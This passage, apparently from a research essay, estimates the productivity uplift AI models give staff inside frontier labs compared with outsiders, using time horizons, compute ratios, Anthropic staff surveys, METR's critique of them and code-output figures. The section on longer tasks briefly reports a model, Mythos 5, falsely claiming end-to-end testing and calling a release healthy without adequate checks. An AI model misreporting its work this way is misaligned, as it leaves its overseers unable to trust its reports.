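For example, suppose the best public model today has a time horizon of 10 hours. A lab with a four-month lead would have a model that reaches about 22 hours. Even the best public model available for a study six months ago would have reached only about 3 hours.

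The time horizon grows by a factor of 3.2 over a six-month study lag, which is more than it grows over a four-month lead. For most of the studies in the previous section, age is therefore probably a bigger problem than the labs' secrecy. Outsiders can reduce this lag without a lab's help by publishing faster or by repeating a study each time a better model comes out.

### Why longer tasks don't mean equally large uplift

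A model with twice the time horizon doesn't let people get twice as much done. One reason is that the time horizon is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose a task takes a researcher 14 hours by hand, a model succeeds at it half the time, and checking the result takes two hours. When the model fails, the researcher does the task by hand, so the task takes 2 + 0.5 × 14 = 9 hours on average, a task speedup of 1.56.

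If a lab's internal model has twice that time horizon, the gain in its success rate depends on how quickly models get worse as tasks get longer. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 14 hours at a 50% success rate but only one hour at 80%, so the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over 3.8 doublings of task length. If each doubling changes the odds by the same factor, that factor is about 1.44, and doubling the horizon raises the success rate on the 14-hour task from 50% to 59%. The task then takes 7.7 hours on average, a speedup of 1.81. A lead of 3.6 months therefore doubles the time horizon but raises the speedup on this task by only 16%.

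The example assumes that researchers notice every failure, but they may miss some, and checking can take longer when a model misreports its work. Anthropic describes one case in which Mythos 5 falsely reported testing some work end to end, and another in which it reported a production release as healthy without enough checking. Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively before release but concluded that it was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the more senior ones.

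METR's tasks also cover only part of what researchers do. The benchmark measures software engineering, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often share its chart as evidence that AI could soon replace many other knowledge workers. Todd adds that the tasks are better defined than much research, and guesses that a model like Opus 4.6 should let researchers automate less than half of their work.

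As in the 40-hour week example, the work that people still do by hand limits the gain. An internal model that raised the automated share from 40% to 45% could raise the speedup on the same work from 1.67x to 1.82x at most, however much longer its time horizon was.

Even on the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI didn't use its best model for every step. It used GPT-6 Astra to turn the proof into a form a computer could check, which took 17 hours. A better internal model adds little on steps that a public model can already do well enough.

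These calculations could understate the value of a longer time horizon. Researchers may change what they work on, and Todd makes an exception for people who can switch to projects that use huge amounts of basic engineering. Some projects also become possible only when a model is good enough. Mathematicians had failed to settle the Navier–Stokes question for about 90 years, so counting the hours the model saved makes little sense. If AI research contains problems like that, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal on some of them and hardly at all on the rest.

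### Why the gap grows when progress speeds up

The same release lag produces a larger capability gap when models improve faster. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, about twice the doubling time at the newer pace. The article predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, which would narrow the gap.

If time horizons double every D months, a model L months ahead of public models has a time horizon 2^(L/D) times as long as theirs. For a four-month lead, that factor was 1.5 when the doubling time was seven months and is 2.2 now that it is about 3.5 months. If the doubling time halved again to 1.8 months, the factor would be 4.7. Lab staff would then be using much better models than the public, even though their lead was still four months.

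To keep the factor at 1.5 when the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, a lab would have had to cut its lead from four months to about two. That may be hard, because more capable models can need more safeguards before release, as Mythos Preview did. Studies also go out of date faster. The models described by a six-month-old result now have less than a third of the time horizon of current public models, down from a little over half.

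## What custom scaffolds, more compute and reorganised work add

A lab researcher would probably gain more from a model than an outside programmer would, even if both got it at the same time. The lab has scaffolds for its own code and experiments, its staff can run the model without a customer's bills or usage limits, and it has reorganised their work around agents.

### Scaffolds for the lab's own work

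An agent that starts on an unfamiliar project has to work out how the code fits together, which tests matter and which ideas have already failed. In METR's first trial, one reason for the slowdown was that the AI lacked knowledge nobody had written down. A lab can write down what its researchers know and have its scaffold give it to every agent. The scaffold can also let agents launch experiments and run the lab's own tests before a person reviews the work.

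In the previous section's example, the speedup on a 14-hour task was 1.56. Suppose a better scaffold raises the same model's success rate from 50% to 70%, and its automatic tests cut checking from two hours to one. The task then takes 1 + 0.3 × 14 = 5.2 hours, a speedup of 2.69, compared with 1.81 from doubling the model's time horizon. The scaffold's figures are invented, but gains of that size would matter more than a lead of a few months.

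Anthropic's staff put a lot of effort into work of this kind, which *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, calls "meta-work". It includes writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing the work of other agents, and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some of that is routine management of agents, so the 22% isn't all investment in better tools.

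### What scaffold and compute did together on Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a project since 2024 to put a proof into a form a computer can check.

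Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how one researcher, Tianyi Peng, tested how far Claude could get with formalising the proof. Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard noted in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude had followed a 1995 exposition of the proof, while his own project was formalising a more modern one.

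According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026), dozens of agents on a platform called Prove2Me ran an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. If 50 agents worked day and night for 11 days, they put in 13,200 hours, which is more than six years of 40-hour weeks. A customer with one agent and a weekly usage limit couldn't have done that much work in the same time, even with the same model.

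It is hard to say how much the special platform contributed to the achievement. Anthropic later reproduced the proof with 1,000 agents, an early version of Fable 5.2, general tools and a shared database. The model, the number of agents and the scaffold all changed, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. The second run suggests that a specialised scaffold may become unnecessary with a better model and more copies of it.

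AI research is also less suited to large teams of agents than this proof was. Lean can check each step automatically, and agents can work on thousands of steps at once. An experiment on a new training method may need many chips for days, and someone then has to interpret the result.

### Running the model without a customer's limits

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes inference compute as the computing power a model of a given size can use to respond to a prompt. With more of it, a model can think for longer or attempt the same task several times. A lab can also run many agents on different tasks, and its researchers don't have to save their usage for the jobs that seem most worthwhile.

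The benefit of extra attempts depends on whether automatic tests can identify a correct one. In the 14-hour example, suppose each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. If tests pick out a correct attempt whenever there is one, the researcher spends two hours checking only that attempt. Without such tests, the researcher checks attempts one at a time, spending two hours on each, until one is right. If every attempt fails, the researcher does the task by hand.

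| Attempts | Speedup with automatic tests | Speedup with checking by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56x | 1.56x |
| 4 | 4.9x | 3.0x |
| 10,000 | 7.0x | 3.5x |

Four attempts at a task give most of the benefit, and going up to 10,000 adds little. In practice, returns would probably diminish faster, because an error in interpreting the task is likely to recur. Extra compute helps more when it goes to different tasks, as long as the researcher has enough useful ones and can keep up with the results.

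In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents active at the same time on its most used internal platform alone, according to 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company has a little over 3,500 employees, so that is more than eight agents per employee.

Wilmers and colleagues report that in the same month, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. 박정환 reports in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) that the ratio in the research organisation was 19 to 1. For a 40-hour week, that is 760 agent hours per person, or between four and five agents running day and night.

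These ratios depend on how Anthropic counts the hours. It adds up the hours of subagents, which an agent starts by itself, so one request can produce many agent hours. It leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes but may include shorter ones, and it assumes that every employee works 40 hours. But 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* notes that the 6 to 1 figure excludes agents that run entirely by themselves. An agent hour isn't worth an employee hour, so a ratio of 19 to 1 is compatible with a labour uplift far below 19.

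### Do labs use 10,000 times more compute?

The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote that AI companies use their AIs with "like 10,000x more compute than us plebs", and so can do much more even with the same models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the post, which includes no calculation. The figure's accuracy depends mostly on which members of the public Wildeford meant.

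Employees' token use allows one check (a token is a piece of text, here about three quarters of a word). Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, picks out an estimate from the employment study that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week. At the study's assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, the output is

424 × 60 × 250 = 6.36 million words, or about 8.5 million tokens.

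Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 customer sessions in Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had four turns, and Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words in each, or about 9,600 words per session. The lab employee's weekly output therefore equals about 660 customer sessions.

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If their sessions last half an hour, they have 40 a week, and the lab employee gets 17 times as much output. If sessions last two hours, the ratio is 66. For the ratio to reach 10,000, the customer would have to start only one session every 15 weeks. A larger model uses more compute per word, so if the lab's model needed five times as much, the compute ratios would be about 80 and 330. Agents that run by themselves would raise the ratios further, by an unknown amount.

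Comparing costs gives a similar result. At an assumed price of $50 per million output tokens, 8.5 million tokens cost $424 a week. Agents also read a lot of text, and if that doubles the bill, the total is about $44,000 a year. This is 18 times the cost of a $200-a-month subscription and 184 times the cost of a $20-a-month one. Ten thousand times the cost of the $20 subscription would be $2.4 million a year for each employee, or $8.4 billion for 3,500 employees. Subscriptions may include more compute than the same money would buy at the per-token price, which would make the true ratios smaller.

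The claim looks much more plausible if "us plebs" means the average chatbot user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* gives a median estimate that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. About half of its compute that year went to serving around a billion users, so each user had on average less than a thousandth of a chip. Ten thousand times as much is 8.7 chips, and giving that many to each of Anthropic's 3,500 employees would take about 30,500 chips, or 2.6% of the 1.19 million that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had.

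That share seems possible, though 30,500 chips would be about one for each agent on Anthropic's busiest platform, and a chip can usually serve several requests at once. Dividing all of Anthropic's computing power among its staff would give a ratio of about 390,000, but most of that power is presumably used to train models, run experiments or serve customers.

| Lab employee compared with | Measure | Ratio |
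|---|---|---|
| Claude Code user, 40 sessions a week | Words of output | 17 |
| Claude Code user, 10 sessions a week | Words of output | 66 |
| $200-a-month subscriber | Assumed cost | 18 |
| $20-a-month subscriber | Assumed cost | 184 |
| Engineer with a $44,000 yearly AI budget | Assumed cost | 1 |
| Average chatbot user | Chips, if 2.6% of Anthropic's run agents for staff | 10,000 |

Participants in uplift studies are mostly programmers who use coding agents, so a ratio in the tens or hundreds is more relevant to them than 10,000. As the example with repeated attempts showed, even a ratio of 100 doesn't mean the lab employee gets 100 times the benefit.

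### Human attention became the bottleneck

Anthropic's agents already produce more than its staff can deal with. An engineer or researcher who read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of what their agents wrote. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with real emergencies.

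If an agent spends 80% of a session waiting, a model that answers instantly can shorten the session by only a fifth, a speedup of 1.25. Halving the waiting time would shorten it by 40%, a speedup of 1.67, so reorganising work can add more than a better model or more compute. The employee doesn't necessarily lose the time the agent spends waiting, because they may be busy with other agents. Hochstein notes that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

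The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported an earlier form of the same problem, in which human code review delayed the growing amount of code Claude wrote.

Anthropic's staff have also tried to hand some of the checking to agents. Some have one agent review another's output, and some use an agent to sort through requests from other agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people wrote all the code in the company's early days and later copied snippets from chatbots, whereas agents can now delegate hours of work to other agents. A product design team that used to write short texts for the website handed that work to Claude and moved on to writing prompts and tests for it. Around a third of the managers of machine learning teams said AI had led them to hire less.

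Reorganising also has drawbacks. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown and hired more non-technical staff. But meeting time is also up 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

### How much would remain with the same model?

Customers can copy much of this. The software company that He and colleagues studied did not limit its developers' use of Cursor and Claude Code. At the prices assumed above, a firm with 1,000 engineers could match the interactive agent output of Anthropic's technical staff for $44 million a year, which is probably much less than it pays the engineers. Firms can also change how people work. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it.

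Computing power for experiments is much harder to buy than agents. Giving one researcher 2,000 chips for a year costs $35 million at $2 per chip-hour, about 800 times the assumed bill for agents. An outside researcher with the same agents but few chips could write hundreds of experiments but couldn't run most of them.

The 40-hour week gives a rough idea of the remaining gap. If half of the week goes to jobs like the 14-hour task, an outsider with a speedup of 1.56 on those jobs gets a ratio of 1.22 on the week's old work. A lab researcher with the better scaffold gets 1.46, and one who uses the outsider's scaffold but has four attempts and automatic tests gets 1.66. The lab's advantage on the week's old work is therefore a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, and it could not exceed 1.64 even if the lab's tools cut the time for those jobs to zero. These figures are guesses that assume the outsider is an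 ordinary subscriber. For a well-funded AI company that builds its own scaffolds, the factor might be close to 1. The lab's advantage could exceed 1.4 where agents make new kinds of project possible.

Some of the difference an outsider would see between a lab and a trial comes from the users' expertise. Anthropic found that one prompt from an expert led Claude to write about 3,200 words, compared with about 600 for a novice using the same product. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, output rises by only 13% for each step on a five-point scale of expertise, so the top level gets about 1.6 times as much as the bottom. Most of the fivefold difference therefore seems to come from what experts work on and other differences between the groups. Lab researchers are experts in their own experiments, so they would probably get more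 output per prompt than an average customer even without special tools.

Anthropic's evidence about its own staff has the same problem. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters' code output rose. But they warn that "tool adoption is not random" (quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior*, 2026), and people who expect to benefit most may start first. Employees also described constant pressure to move fast and use Claude for everything, which could raise agent hours without raising the value of the work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) reports that outside researchers have questioned the study's motives and framing because it came out shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic published totals and charts but no raw data, so outsiders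 can't check how much of the increase came from agents rather than from the people who chose to use them.

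## What lab staff report about their own speedup

Outside trials can't cover unreleased models, but a lab can ask its own staff how much more they get done with those models. Anthropic has published results from four such surveys since August 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to have published anything comparable, so nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic.

### Four surveys at Anthropic

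*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025. The best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, both publicly available. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and getting 50% more done because of it, an uplift of 1.5. They recalled that the gain a year earlier was 20%.

Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* chose from bands, such as 40–60% more done in the same time, and 14% chose the highest, "more than 100%". The average therefore depends on what number Anthropic assigned to that band. If it counted those people as gaining 110% when they really gained 300%, the average should have been 77%, not 50%.

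The question was also about the amount of work, not its value. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise, which is about 16% of all their work. If that extra work was worthless, the uplift falls from 1.5 to roughly 1.26.

About half of the respondents answered a post in the company's chat channels, and the rest answered a direct message. The form asked for their names. Anthropic acknowledges that keen users may have been more likely to respond and that staff may have exaggerated. It points out that merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code. But AI may account for only part of that rise, as it did for the increase that He and colleagues studied.

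For the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic asked 18 technical staff to spend over two hours testing the model on their own research tasks. Most of them were among the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. The median uplift was 2x and the mean was 3.2x. One of Anthropic's conditions for ruling out a dangerous level of research ability was a median below 3x. The model met this condition, but would not have if the condition had used the mean.

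Most of the 18 staff would rather have lost access to Opus 4.5 than to Claude Code. Anthropic concluded that the scaffold contributed more than the model. That may go too far, since people who lost Opus 4.5 could presumably have switched to a slightly older Claude model. But their preference suggests that much of the reported uplift came from a product outsiders could also buy.

The third survey, for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, covered 16 staff. Their estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8, with a median of 2 and a mean of 2.5. The mean was lower than for Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.6 was the better model, probably because Anthropic no longer surveyed mainly the heaviest users. Without the one person who answered 8, the mean would have been about 2.15.

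In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. That condition should exclude Cadillac tasks, if respondents took it seriously. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

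They also had little experience with the model, which Anthropic's staff had started using widely only on 24 February. People with a new tool probably think first of the jobs it has made much faster, and may take longer to notice which other jobs now hold them up.

| Date | Model | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x (average) |
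| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | 2x (median), 3.2x (mean) |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | 2x (median), 2.5x (mean) |
| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130 people from research teams | About 4x (median) |

The table doesn't show how fast uplift grew, because Anthropic changed both the questions and the kind of people it asked. The better model and the new sample could each explain part of the jump from 2 to 4 between February and March.

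Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower number in a podcast interview that February. He guessed that coding models were speeding up the company's work by 15–20% in total, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. If he meant the overall pace of AI progress, Redwood Research's conversion would put labour uplift at about 1.4 to 1.6.

### What METR found wrong with the February survey

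Anthropic used the Opus 4.6 survey mainly to judge whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. In a risk report that month, it used the answers as its main evidence that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a risky field of science.

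The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who thought the chance was 2% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 45%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

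METR also thought the wording might lead staff to understate what the model could do. Staff read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model needed ASL-4, a stricter level of its safety rules. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 participants didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, and afterwards reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it had only summaries of the conversations. METR objected to following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk.

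These criticisms mostly concern the question on replacing researchers, but the same 16 people also gave the estimates with a median of 2. It isn't obvious which way their answers were biased, because pride in Claude could lead employees to answer high, and knowing that a high answer could bring stricter safety rules could lead them to answer low. METR's experience with its own trials also made it sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their work at all.

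Anthropic asked a separate group of 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to with three months of scaffold work. This time Anthropic didn't follow up with anyone, although it suspected doing so would have lowered the numbers.

### Could the fourfold figure be right?

The fourfold figure first appeared in the Mythos Preview system card, where Anthropic gave it as the rough geometric mean of answers from technical staff. The card didn't include the question or the number of respondents. Anthropic wrote that the figure fitted its own experience of the model, but that speeding up individual tasks doesn't speed up research progress by the same amount.

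In April, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that a real fourfold labour uplift would be startling. If he came to believe it, his median forecast for an AI that can fully automate coding would move from four years away to about 1.3, and his forecast for AI that matches people at AI research and development from five years away to about 2.5. The forecasts would shorten mostly because an AI that was already so useful would have to be much closer to those milestones than he had thought, and less because he would expect faster progress.

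This argument shows that the figure matters, but it isn't evidence that the figure is wrong. Someone who already expected AI to automate coding within a year could accept both the argument and the fourfold uplift. Greenblatt's doubts rest more on conversations with people at Anthropic. He thought employees who had considered the question in reasonable detail would put labour uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. His own guess was 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering alone.

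The poll and Greenblatt's guess may be closer than they look. Suppose the respondents were thinking of the tasks they use AI for, and those tasks used to take up half of their week. If AI made that half 4 times faster, the same week's work would take 62.5% as long, an overall speedup of 1.6. Another crude correction gives almost the same number. Programmers in METR's first trial overestimated their time savings by 40 percentage points. An uplift of 4 means a time saving of 75%, and subtracting 40 points leaves 35%, which is a speedup of 1.54. The match may be a coincidence, because the same correction gives implausible results for lower poll answers.

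Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. He also suggested surveying employees who understand the different definitions of uplift, even if they don't represent the whole staff. A few careful answers from them would probably be more useful than 130 quick ones, provided they weren't also the most enthusiastic employees.

### Eight times as much code, then 45

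Anthropic also counts the lines of code each engineer merges per day. That number was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose after Claude began to run code by itself in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level, and Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May. In October, Infobae reported on a securities filing in which Anthropic put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic may have counted code differently in the filing, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

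Output had probably started rising before Mythos Preview arrived, perhaps because of Opus 4.6, better scaffolds or more practice with agents. According to METR, code per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, but staff had the model in wide use for only the last 36 of that quarter's 90 days. If they had kept producing code at the old rate until 24 February, they would have needed to average nearly 11 times the baseline afterwards to reach 5.8 for the quarter. In the second quarter, when they had the model throughout, they averaged only eight.

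Some staff also overestimated Mythos Preview's work in the first weeks of internal use, crediting it with several major research contributions of its own. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only claims that the model had contributed something, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

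Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code does work that nobody would have done without AI. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were evidently useful, but Anthropic would probably never have had someone spend four years on them.

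The quality of the code may have varied too. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now, though not all staff agree. If this view is right, some of the code in the earlier counts was worth less per line, and the value of the output has grown faster than the number of lines.

A few very heavy users can also raise the average without changing most people's work much. If nine engineers out of ten wrote three times as much code as before and the tenth wrote 53 times as much, the average would be eight times as much.

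### How much uplift does eightfold code imply?

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to answer this in the July note on researcher uplift, although some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. He starts with a researcher whose output Y depends on code C and on all other work N:

Y = C^β · N^(1−β)

If a researcher produces M times as much code and their other work stays the same, their labour uplift U is M^β, where β is the share of time they spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes β is 0.5, so eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83. METR's example of the 40-hour week uses the same formula.

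The formula fixes how easily code can substitute for other work, so Kwa also tries a more general one:

Y = (β·C^ρ + (1−β)·N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

As in Demirer and colleagues' model, σ is how easily one input can replace the other. Researchers now choose how to divide their time so as to get the most research done. If AI multiplies the code they write per hour by g, then

U = (β·g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

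M is known, so these equations give g and U for any assumed σ. The last column below applies them to the third-quarter figure, which came out after Kwa's note.

| σ | Coding speedup if M = 8 | Time spent coding if M = 8 | Labour uplift if M = 8 | Labour uplift if M = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x | 3.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x | 6.7x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x | 12.2x |

When M is 8, the uplift hardly depends on σ, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time out of coding, so they could only have produced eight times as much code if AI made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a smaller speedup is enough. These effects almost cancel when M is near e², or about 7.4. When M is 45, they don't cancel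 and the uplift could be anywhere from 3.7 to 12.2, so that later, more dramatic figure is much less informative.

Kwa then accounts for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. If low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the uplift is 2.33 to 2.66. His central estimate is about 2.5. This assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

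The result depends much more on β, the share of their time researchers used to spend coding, and Kwa says he is very unsure of its value. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.87 if that share was 30% and 4.29 if it was 70%.

The uplift estimate also depends on how much of the code is padding. Ten programmers in METR's first trial did some tasks with AI and some without, and wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. The confidence interval was wide, from 1.22 to 2.57, and the models were old. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 reduces it to 4.4, which lowers Kwa's range to 1.84–2.08. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. He put the increase in real code at about 2.5 times, which gives an uplift of 1.58 under the simple formula.

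The average also hides differences between people. In the example with one very heavy user out of ten, the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.73 for each of nine engineers and 7.3 for the tenth, which averages 2.29 instead of 2.83.

The weakest assumption is probably that researchers divide their time well. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at 0.25 for software. If that value held for Anthropic's research, coding would have to be about 270 times as fast as before, and staff would spend under 2% of their time on it. Kwa rejects such low values of σ because they imply absurd figures like these. But people may instead be writing more code than is useful, because it is easy and fun or because they feel pressure to use Claude for everything. If σ were 0.25 and staff still spent half of their time coding at eight times the old speed, labour uplift would be only 1.26.

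Research may well differ from the commercial software that Demirer and colleagues studied, and a labour uplift of 1.26 seems too low for staff who no longer write most of their own code. Anthropic's uplift in spring 2026 seems most likely to have been between 1.5 and 2.5. Greenblatt's and Rush's numbers are near the bottom of that range, and Kwa's central estimate is at the top. An uplift of 4 is possible, but only if AI helped nearly as much with the rest of the job as with code. The uplift was probably higher by autumn, although the jump to 45 times as much code doesn't show by how much.

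### Why inside and outside results don't subtract

Most of the difference between the results of Anthropic's poll and METR's second trial probably has nothing to do with what happens inside labs. The poll gives an uplift of 4, which is 3.3 times the task speedup of 1.22 that the trial gives for the returning programmers.

Suppose outsiders' true uplift is 1.8 and the trial measures 1.2 because its keenest users dropped out. Anthropic's staff have a true uplift of 2.25 but report 4. The two published numbers differ by a factor of

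4 / 1.2 = 3.33 = 1.25 × 1.78 × 1.5.

Only the 1.25 is a real difference in uplift between insiders and outsiders. The 1.78 comes from exaggeration in the poll, and the 1.5 from people dropping out of the trial.

Outsiders' results differ from each other by nearly as much. The median speedup of 3 in METR's early 2026 survey is 2.5 times the speedup measured for returning programmers in the trial.

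It is better to compare surveys with other surveys. METR's respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. If that multiple grew at a steady rate, it was about 1.55 in August 2025, when Anthropic's staff reported a multiple of 1.5 with models that were also available to the public. In spring 2026, after Anthropic's staff had received Mythos Preview, they reported a multiple of 4, which is 1.33 times the speedup of 3 that METR's respondents reported.

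A factor of 1.33 is roughly what one would expect if access to an unreleased model gave insiders a modest advantage. But Anthropic asked about output on projects that staff would have done anyway, while METR asked about speed and value separately. METR's answers on value had medians of 1.4 to 2, and Anthropic's figure is 2 to 2.9 times as high as those. The choice of question therefore changes the apparent gap by a larger factor than 1.33. Neither Anthropic nor METR checked the answers against measured results for the same people.

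## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

When lab staff get more uplift from AI than outsiders do, the extra uplift speeds up AI progress by less than it speeds up the staff's own work. Researchers have to test their ideas, and an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them when AI has written the code in an hour. Part of the progress also comes from training models with more computing power, which a lab can buy regardless of how productive its staff are.

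### A formula for the conversion

A model's capability depends on how much computing power the lab trains it with and how efficiently the lab's methods use that power. Research improves the methods. An advance that achieves the same capability with half the training compute is a compute multiplier of 2. Cotra treats overall capability as the product of training compute and all the compute multipliers found so far.

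In the example from Anthropic's scaling policy, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold a year, so each supplies half the progress. Let s be the share of progress that comes from research advances when researchers have no AI. Larger training runs supply the rest, 1 − s, and the formula assumes that AI doesn't change how fast training runs grow.

The speed of research, R, depends on labour L and experiment compute K:

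R = L^a · K^(1−a)

Here a is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. Doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research. If AI multiplies labour by u, the labour uplift, and experiment compute stays the same, research goes u^a times as fast. The progress multiplier relative to progress without AI is therefore

m = (1 − s) + s·u^a.

For illustration, let s be 0.6 and a be 0.5. A labour uplift of 4 then doubles the speed of research, so m is 0.4 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. An uplift of 1.2, close to what METR's second trial found for returning programmers, gives an m of 1.06. An uplift of 10 gives an m of about 2.3.

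So an outsider who estimates a lab's uplift at 1.2 when it is really 10 is off by a factor of about eight on uplift, but only about two on the speed of progress. The formula also shrinks smaller gaps, such as the one in the previous section's example, where outsiders had a true uplift of 1.8 and Anthropic's staff had 2.25, or 25% more. The corresponding progress multipliers are 1.20 and 1.30, a difference of 8%.

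The factor of two can make the outsider's mistake look less serious than it is. AI adds 6% to the speed of progress at an uplift of 1.2 and 130% at an uplift of 10, which is over 20 times as much. Someone relying on the lower figure would also wrongly conclude that AI had not doubled the lab's pace.

The results depend on s and a, and nobody has measured either of them well. The last column below gives the labour uplift that would double progress, which is (1 + 1/s)^(1/a).

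| s | a | m if u = 1.2 | m if u = 4 | m if u = 10 | u needed for m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.60 | 2.30 | 7.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.03 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 26 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.08 | 1.98 | 3.41 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.86 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.80 | 2.73 | 5.1 |
| 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.07 | 1.76 | 2.70 | 5.3 |

At an uplift of 1.2 the inputs hardly matter. At 10, the multiplier can be anything from 1.6 to 3.4, mostly because of a.

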